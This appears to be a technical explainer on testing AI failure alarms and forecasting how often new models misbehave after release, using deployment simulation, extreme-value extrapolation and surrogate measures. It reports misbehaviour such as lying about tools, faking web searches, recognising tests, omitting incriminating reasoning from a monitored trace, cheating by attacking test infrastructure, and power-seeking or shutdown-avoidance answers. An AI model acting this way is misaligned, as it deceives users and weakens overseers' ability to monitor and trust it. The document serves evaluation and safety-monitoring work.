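Auditing a random sample of unflagged runs can find failures that nobody reported, but ruling out rare ones takes a very large sample. If reviewers found no failures in 3,000 such runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 missed failures in ten million unflagged runs.

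### Running a live trial

A live trial tests the alarm on new runs as they happen. Before it starts, the evaluator freezes the whole setup, including the signals, weights, threshold, warning horizon, failure definition and grader's instructions. Abbasi and colleagues froze their plan for testing AlignmentCheck by recording its hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone edits the file.

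The score then runs silently, without affecting the agent or being shown to anyone who could step in or label the outcome. The software timestamps and stores each score as soon as it is computed. Scores recomputed later from complete logs would be unreliable, because some entries may have reached the log too late to be used for an alarm.

The trial has to run long enough to include a fair number of failures. If 2% of runs fail, 5,000 runs will contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate a recall of 60% to within about ten percentage points. The evaluator also needs outcomes for unflagged runs, because reviewing only flagged runs would show the alarm's precision but not how many failures it missed.

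Results should be split by period and by model version. Suppose a company replaces version A of its agent with version B after eight weeks:

| Weeks | Agent | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Version A | 36 of 60 (60%) | 294 of 2,940 (10%) |
| 5–8 | Version A | 35 of 60 (58%) | 300 of 2,940 (10%) |
| 9–12 | Version B | 20 of 60 (33%) | 970 of 2,940 (33%) |
| All | Both | 91 of 180 (51%) | 1,564 of 8,820 (18%) |

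The alarm works well on version A and no better than chance on version B, but the totals make it look mediocre and still usable overall. The evaluator also has to record changes in tools, settings and user groups, since failure rates can vary within a single deployment. Huo and colleagues point out that developers often can't tell whether a failure came from a defect, chance or the environment, and these records help them narrow down the cause.

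If the results hold up, the operator can switch on the alarm. When a new score replaces an old one, the old one can keep running silently for comparison, as it did at the four health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

### When the alarm hides the outcome

Once an alarm stops a run, nobody learns whether that run would have failed. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, 200 would fail. The alarm flags 120 of those failures and 980 good runs. If it stops all 1,100, the operator sees the outcomes of only the other 8,900, 80 of which fail.

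Any simple way of filling the gap gives a wrong answer. Counting every stopped run as a failure makes the alarm look perfectly precise and raises its apparent recall to 1,100 out of 1,180, or 93%. Leaving the stopped runs out makes its recall zero, because it missed every remaining failure. Retraining on the remaining runs would also be harmful, because they exclude the failures with the clearest warning signs.

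Alerts that only prompt people to act can also distort the outcomes. In the hospital study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert might lead a doctor to order both, so a false alarm could be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates were similar to earlier ones, which suggests the effect was small, but they know of no standard solution.

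For an alarm that stops runs, one solution is to let a random fraction of flagged runs continue. Suppose the operator exempts 10%. Of the 110 exempted runs, about 12 will fail and 98 will succeed. Each one stands for ten flagged runs, so:

estimated failures among flagged runs = failures among exempted runs ÷ exempted fraction = 12 ÷ 0.10 = 120

Adding the 80 failures among unflagged runs to the 120 among flagged runs gives 200, the correct total. The estimated recall of 60% (120 ÷ 200) and estimated precision of 11% (12 ÷ 110) both match the true values.

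The estimate is rough at first because it depends on only about 12 failures. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 47% to 71%. If the operator handles 10,000 runs a month, six months of exemptions would narrow the interval to about 55% to 65%.

The software has to choose at random which alarms to ignore. A person would probably pick the ones that looked harmless, which would make the estimated precision too low. The software should also decide once per run whether to ignore alarms, not separately at each alarm. If each alarm had a 10% chance of being ignored, a run that set off five alarms would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finishing, so the worst runs would almost never appear in the data.

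In every 10,000 runs, exempting 10% of flagged runs lets through about 12 failures and 98 good runs that the alarm would have stopped. By the earlier cost rule, the exemptions do net harm only if stopping a bad run gains more than about eight times what stopping a good one loses, which is likely for serious failures. If each failure did $10,000 of damage, the exemptions would allow about $120,000 of damage.

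Estimating recall does not justify knowingly letting an agent delete a live database or harm a patient. The operator could instead let the flagged run continue in an isolated copy of the system and record what happens. This works if the copy behaves like the original, which is hard to arrange when the run involves real customers or outside services. A person could also review each stopped run and judge whether it would have failed, but the resulting labels would include the reviewer's errors.

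The operator may be able to exempt only the flagged runs whose actions can be undone. The resulting estimate then covers only those runs. To judge how well the alarm works on the most dangerous runs, the operator would have to rely on the silent trial, which becomes less informative each time the agent changes.

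## Forecasting how often a new model will fail after release

A live trial needs a system that people already use, but a developer has to decide whether to release a new model before that point. The useful quantity for this decision is a failure rate, such as the number of bad replies per 100,000, rather than a warning about any one conversation. The rate depends on the situations the model will meet and on how often it fails in each:

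failure rate = Σ P(situation) × P(failure | situation)

Most safety tests measure how often a model fails in situations that testers wrote or selected because they are difficult. A model that fails 5% of such tests might fail in 1% of ordinary conversations or in 0.001% of them. To forecast the failure rate after release, a developer needs a realistic mix of situations, and the obvious source is the conversations people had with the previous model.

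### How deployment simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will fail after release. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model and cuts off each conversation after the sampled message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 for a calculation in the fourth message of a conversation, GPT-5.4 receives the conversation up to and including that request and writes its own answer.

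An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. The developer adds any that matter to the list, fixes the grader's instructions for each kind, and has the grader label the simulated replies. The share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels a sample of real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the share flagged there with the forecast.

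The same grader produces both rates, so comparing them shows how well the simulation matches real use but not whether the grader is right.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation, which leaves out anything that develops as users respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

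### The test on four releases

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results mostly describe ordinary chat.

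Graders built on GPT-5 checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about tools and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the outcomes the next day, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to them, but they made these forecasts after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

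The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used the previous model's failure rates as its forecast. The other used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of past user prompts that had led models to misbehave. The researchers converted scores on these hard prompts into rates by fitting a line through the logarithms of the test scores and observed rates of three earlier models. The hard prompts covered only nine of the categories, all disallowed content.

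### How the forecasts did

Nine categories and three new releases give 27 changes in failure rate. The observed rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes, while the hard prompts correctly predicted 7.

The gap between the simulation and the hard prompts is somewhat smaller than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply in the test, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 large changes and the hard prompts on 7 of 10. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, both close to chance.

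Forecasting the rate itself is harder than forecasting its direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
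|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which the previous rate could not have shown. But it also forecast that calculator hacking would fall to about a sixth of its earlier rate. That rate tripled instead, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Chance cannot explain an error this large, because 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the observed rate but only three or four at the forecast rate.

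Some of the smaller errors were consistent across models. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of harassment was between 52% and 58% of the observed rate. A steady bias like this matters less for predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, because the researchers compared one simulated rate with another, which largely cancels the bias.

To judge the rate forecasts as a whole, the researchers scored each category by how improbable the forecast made the later observations:

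score = −(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) ÷ N

Here N is the number of real replies, K is the number that the grader flagged and p is the forecast rate. A lower score is better. The simulation scored lower in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of a forecast that reused the previous rate (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common categories. Excluding only the fabricated-facts category would have put the simulation ahead, so the result is weak evidence in either direction.

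The simulation had a lower score than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories and a better average (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release, which used the less realistic simulation, were not significantly better than either alternative.

The simulation was more accurate than using the previous model's rate as the forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a developer can't identify those categories before release, and the previous rate is necessarily wrong by at least that factor in all of them. A fairer check selects categories by their forecasts. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight rates moved in the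 forecast direction. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason to investigate before release, but it isn't reliable enough to settle the decision.

### Where the errors came from

The researchers separated two sources of error by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users in the simulated environment. If the simulation were perfect, this replay would give the same failure rates as real use. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

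forecast ÷ observed rate = (forecast ÷ replay rate) × (replay rate ÷ observed rate)

The ratio of forecast to replay rate shows the effect of using conversations from the older model's users. The ratio of replay rate to observed rate shows how far the simulated environment differs from the real service. The two errors can cancel out, so the forecast looks exact if old conversations double the rate and the environment halves it.

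Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this. Their explanation is encouraging because a software mismatch is easier to correct than a change in what users ask. Only forecasts for later releases can show whether the fix removes the large errors.

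The age of the conversations also matters, because usage drifts. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions explain some of this variation. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would probably have worked better. For the GPT-5.5 system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI used recent GPT-5.4 conversations and still listed drift as a limitation.

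### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It can make test results misleading, because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Past conversations should contain fewer signs of testing than purpose-built tests do, since real users wrote them for their own reasons.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete records to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. They also searched it for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee its work. The comparison included tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading) and SWE-Bench, a public coding benchmark:

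| Share of records | Real use | Simulated use | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector says "test" | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Model mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 29.1% |

By all three measures, simulated use looks much more like real use than like a test. The 5.4% for real use seems to arise because many of those users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

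The detector mostly relied on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions, so it might miss subtler differences. The other two measures depend on what the model writes, so they can miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it. But the same limits apply to the real conversations, so these limits do not explain why the simulated ones look so similar.

The problem has become more pressing with newer models. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, found higher evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

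### Simulating agents that use tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because each step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 continuing work that GPT-5.4 had done.

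The second model's imitation was poor until the researchers gave it the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. To measure this, a judge built on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance, when the model had all of it. A stronger judge might still notice differences.

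When GPT-5.4 continued its own runs with simulated tools, its failure rates were also close to those in real use. This suggests that the simulated environment is realistic, but it does not test a forecast for a new model.

OpenAI has since used the method on a newer agent, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

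Another reason for caution is that the grader judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. According to the same system card, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. Part of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the grader missing more misbehaviour. Astra also did better in several tests that score its actions, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

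### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations, so they would need a public substitute. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

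The forecasts were less accurate but still informative. In the paper by Williams and colleagues, which covers three of the five models, they were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time.

WildChat conversations also elicited calculator hacking, a failure that did not exist when users wrote their messages. GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, did it about as often in these conversations as in real use. The old conversations could elicit it because all it takes is a request that leads the model to use its browser.

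The method was much less accurate for failures in agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Forecast errors for the six categories of this kind were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so the sample offered few chances for these failures to occur.

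Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a model's doubt often appears only in its reasoning.

### What zero observed failures can rule out

A simulation can easily miss a rare failure. If each reply fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with zero failures, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

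(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to exp(−np), so:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Zero failures in 200,000 replies therefore still allows a rate of 1.5 per 100,000. If the model then wrote 100 million replies, it could fail 1,500 times. The table shows how slowly the limit falls, and how likely a simulation is to contain a failure that happens once in ten million replies:

| Simulated replies | Highest rate compatible with zero failures | Chance of seeing a one-in-ten-million failure |
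|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 per 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 1% |
| 200,000 | 1.5 per 100,000 | 2% |
| 1 million | 0.3 per 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 30 million | 0.01 per 100,000 | 95% |

These limits assume that the grader catches every failure. If its recall is s, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). For example, if the grader catches one failure in five and flags none in 200,000 replies, the limit is 7.5 failures per 100,000 replies.

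Ruling out failures that nobody has thought of takes even more data, because an audit may miss something that appears only once. For the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of failure that appeared at least ten times. A failure with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. If there were up to ten such kinds of failure, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%. The audit found nothing new, so they concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred more often than 2.86 times per 100,000 conversations.

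The conclusion depends on how well the audit works, and the evidence for that is one success. The audit, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is little evidence of how well the audit finds rarer or better hidden failures. A simulation of 200,000 replies would also have a higher limit, about 10 per 100,000, than the real conversations did.

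Zero failures in a difficult test have the same limitation. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes hacking exercises with a planted opportunity to cheat by attacking the test's infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. If the test had 300 runs, zero attempts would still be consistent with a true rate of 1%. OpenAI also notes that the exercise covers only two planted services, so even with many more runs, the result would be weak evidence about other tasks.

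### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer may be able to estimate the risk of a rare failure without seeing one. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A prompt that produces dangerous instructions in one reply out of 5,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.02%, though it will almost certainly look safe in a single trial.

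Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, Q(1,000) is roughly the highest value observed. The aim is to estimate Q(100,000) from those 1,000 prompts.

The researchers first convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

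ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest values of many different quantities follow one of only three general patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score falls in a straight line:

ln P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

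At the score ψₙ that only one prompt in n exceeds, the left side is ln(1/n), or −ln n. Solving for ψₙ and converting it back to a probability gives:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. In practice, the formula means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −ln Q(n) by the same amount. Suppose a test shows that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. Then −ln Q(n) has fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, a division by 1.5, and the forecast continues at that pace:

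| n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% | Forecast |

In this example, no prompt in the test regularly produces the behaviour, but a deployment with a million prompts of the same kind would probably include one that produces it about a quarter of the time.

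The same curve can be used to estimate the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability of at least one failure can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to elicit one. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 0.003% chance of eliciting a failure, it is about 95%.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, they generated 100,000 prompts, fitted the formula to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all now old. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less compute than generating thousands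 of replies.

They compared the formula with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than only the highest. The table converts their average errors into factors:

| Forecast | Extreme-value formula | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | About 50 | About 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set level | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure | About 20 | About 300 |

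Most of these probabilities were tiny, which makes an error of a factor of 50 less serious than it sounds, and 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. Larger tests also made the forecasts more accurate. The formula tended to err on the safe side, underestimating the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

A smaller experiment was closer to real use. The researchers collected at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained useful dangerous information. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was typically wrong by a factor of only about 1.5. The probabilities were much higher here, which left less room for large relative errors.

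The method also worked on behaviour that no user had asked for. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, the method's forecast of the share that would do so was typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with over 10,000 for the bell curve.

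In these experiments, the forecast covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the straight line continues that far. The line is fitted to only ten prompts, so a small error in its slope causes a larger forecast error the further the line is extended.

### Making rare failures more common

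Another way to study a rare failure is to make it more common and then correct for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by altering its activations, then samples replies from that version. This technique is called importance sampling, and it weights each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

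estimated probability = average of (1 if harmful, otherwise 0) × P(reply | original) ÷ P(reply | unsafe version)

If half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful and each is 100,000 times less likely from the original model, the original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is 0.5 ÷ 100,000, or 5 in a million. A few hundred replies from the unsafe version might be enough to estimate this, whereas sampling the original model would take millions. But the result applies to one prompt, so a developer still needs to know how often users send prompts like it.

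In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead search across prompts, using only the model's replies. For example, their method might keep the most extreme 10% of a set of prompts, generate similar prompts that are at least as extreme, and repeat. If 20% of the prompts produce the failure after three rounds, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. The researchers could estimate how often models produce extremely long replies with as few as 200 trials.

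That study used strings of words derived from another model's vocabulary as prompts instead of messages from users. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of failure rates in real use.

### When a new model can do new things

Deployment simulation and the extreme-value formula both assume that the situations in the test resemble those after release. Simulation updates how often the model fails in each situation but takes the mix of situations from the past. Jones and colleagues assume that tested and future prompts come from the same source, and they varied only the number of prompts in their experiments.

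This assumption fails when a new model has new abilities, because people start giving it different work. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 replies on familiar tasks. After release, a tenth of its use shifts to a task that earlier models could not do, and it fails at that task 1% of the time. The overall rate becomes:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 per 100,000

A forecast from past conversations would still be about 10 per 100,000, roughly 11 times too low. Simulating more conversations would make the forecast more precise but would not correct it, because none of them would include the new task.

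Williams and colleagues studied four successive releases of one model in the same chat product, and they warn against applying their results to a sudden change in what a model can do. OpenAI made such a change in September 2026, when it used GPT-6 Astra to power always-on personal agents called dots. These agents do long, unsupervised work that is rare in ordinary chats.

A developer can reduce the problem by releasing a new ability to a small group first and using their conversations for the next forecast. By the 3 ÷ n rule, a trial with 10,000 uses of the new ability and no failures would show only that the failure rate is probably below 30 per 100,000. Early users may also be more careful than later ones, and people who want to misuse the model will adapt to what it can do. Developers therefore still need tests designed to provoke severe failures that depend on a new ability, even though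 such tests cannot show how often those failures will happen.

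## Judging a change to the system by its signals

Developers need to know whether a change to a model, such as a new prompt or further training, makes failures rarer. Serious failures are usually too rare to count quickly, so developers may count a warning signal instead. However, a change can make the signal rarer without reducing failures, even if the signal predicts failure well. For example, phrases such as "not working" were more common in the desktop agent's failed runs than in its successful ones, but instructing the agent never to write them would not prevent the failures.

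### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

The best-known example comes from cardiology. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) explains that extra heartbeats after a heart attack are a risk factor for death, and that doctors often treated them with drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment worked as judged by that signal.

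After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). At the placebo group's death rate, about 26 of the treated patients would have died, so the drugs seem to have caused about 37 deaths. Most of the excess deaths were from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

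The researchers did not know how the drugs killed people, but a good predictor can mislead in two general ways. First, the signal and the outcome may share a cause. A damaged heart, for example, could produce both extra beats and a higher risk of death, and suppressing the beats would not repair it. A drug that only suppressed the beats would be useless but not dangerous. Second, a drug may also affect the outcome by some route that the signal doesn't capture, and a drug that raises mortality must do so.

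Hard tasks cause long agent runs and also cause failures, so a limit on run length would reduce the signal without making any task easier. The limit would also cut off some long runs that were about to succeed.

### Prentice's condition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out when a signal can replace the outcome in a comparison of treatments. A test of whether the treatment affects the signal must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. For this to hold, the treatment must provide no further information about the outcome once the signal is known:

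P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Here Y is the outcome, S is the signal and T indicates whether the system has the change. Prentice stated the condition for failure rates over time, but the idea is the same. The signal must also carry information about the outcome, so P(Y | S) must differ from P(Y).

To see why the condition works, write the outcome rate as an average over the values of the signal:

P(Y | T) = Σ P(Y | S = s, T) × P(S = s | T)

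Under Prentice's condition, this becomes:

P(Y | T) = Σ P(Y | S = s) × P(S = s | T)

T now appears only in the last term, so the change can affect the outcome only by altering the signal.

Suppose an agent gets into loops in 20% of its runs, and a change reduces this to 8%:

| Version | Runs with loops | Failures in runs with loops | Failures in other runs | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
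| After, if the condition holds | 8% | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| After, if the agent gives up instead of looping | 8% | 60% | 16.5% | 20% |

In the last row, loops have become much rarer without a comparable drop in failures. The agent no longer loops in 12% of its runs, but 60% of those runs still fail. They now count as loop-free, which raises that group's failure rate from 10% to 16.5%.

Whether a signal is a valid surrogate depends on the change being judged. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might be a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood-pressure drugs but probably not in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, a fall in loops might be good evidence about a change to how an agent handles errors but poor evidence about a switch to another model.

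Even a highly accurate predictor has this problem. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI models that predict heart failure from the heart's electrical activity. Such a prediction is a valid surrogate only if the treatment's effect on heart failure also shows up in the electrical recording. Checking this requires outcomes from treated patients, which the surrogate was supposed to replace. A probe that predicts failure from a model's activations would have the same limitation.

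### The surrogate index

A change may affect failures in several ways, and a set of signals is more likely than a single one to capture them all. The surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, first presented in a 2019 working paper, combines several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome:

index = E(Y | S, X)

The index is the average outcome for cases with signals S and characteristics X, which are fixed beforehand, such as the type of task. Researchers estimate it from older data that contain both signals and outcomes. They then run an experiment that records the signals but not the outcomes, and compare the average index with and without the change.

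In the simplest version, the index is a weighted sum. Suppose we estimate from older runs that each additional percentage point of runs with loops adds 0.3 points to the failure rate, and each additional point of runs with unresolved tool errors adds 0.4. If a change lowers the share of runs with loops by 5 points but raises the share with unresolved errors by 2, its estimated effect on the failure rate is −5 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4, or −0.7 points.

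The estimate requires three assumptions. The experiment must assign the change at random, or at least independently of the outcome once X is known. The signals together must satisfy Prentice's condition. The relationship between signals and outcomes must be the same in the older data as in the experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term outcomes from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. Employment over the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. They suggest building a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme, since one success does not show that an index will work elsewhere.

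The index can fail even if the whole effect of a change passes through the signals. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this happens when something unmeasured affects both the signals and the outcome. On an online platform, people with more free time use the service more both this week and next year, so older data exaggerate how much an increase in use this week would raise use next year. In the worst case, a change improves the index but harms the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that randomising the change does not remove this bias, because the signals themselves are not randomised. For agents, task difficulty is an obvious hidden cause of both the signals and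 the outcome.

### Comparing the effects of past changes

Another approach is to check, across many past changes, whether those that improved the signal also improved the outcome. Schultzberg (2026) applies this to AI products in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*. The signal is the score on an offline evaluation, a set of test tasks that no user sees. The outcome comes from an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Schultzberg calls the relationship between a change's effect on the signal and its effect on the outcome trial-level surrogacy. Prentice's condition is unit-level because it concerns individual patients, users or runs.

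Schultzberg proves with two constructed examples that neither kind of surrogacy implies the other. In one, every change raises the signal by 1 or 2 points. For each size of rise, half of the changes raise the outcome by 1 point and half lower it by 1. Within each change, the effect passes entirely through the signal, so Prentice's condition holds. But the link between signal and outcome differs from change to change, so a rise in the signal can't be used to predict whether the next change will help or harm.

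In the other example, each change raises the signal and the outcome by the same amount, but through separate routes, so its effect on the signal perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. Prentice's condition still fails, because the signal is noisy for each user, and knowing which version the user had would improve the prediction of the outcome.

A team deciding whether to release a change needs to know the trial-level relationship. People usually treat agreement between an AI grader and human graders as evidence that an evaluation is sound, but that agreement does not establish this relationship.

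### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg turns the relationship into a rule. Let x be the measured effect of a new change on the evaluation, and α the highest acceptable risk of a wrong decision:

- ship the change without a live test if P(true effect on the outcome ≤ 0 | x) ≤ α
- kill it if P(true effect on the outcome > 0 | x) ≤ α
- otherwise, run an A/B test

To calculate these probabilities, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects of past changes follow a bell curve in both measures. The predicted effect on the outcome is then:

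m(x) = μ_Y + c ÷ (V_S + e²) × (x − μ_S)

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average effects of past changes on the evaluation and the outcome, c is the covariance between the two effects, V_S is the variance of the true effects on the evaluation, and e is the standard error of the new measurement. A noisier evaluation makes e larger, which pulls the prediction towards μ_Y.

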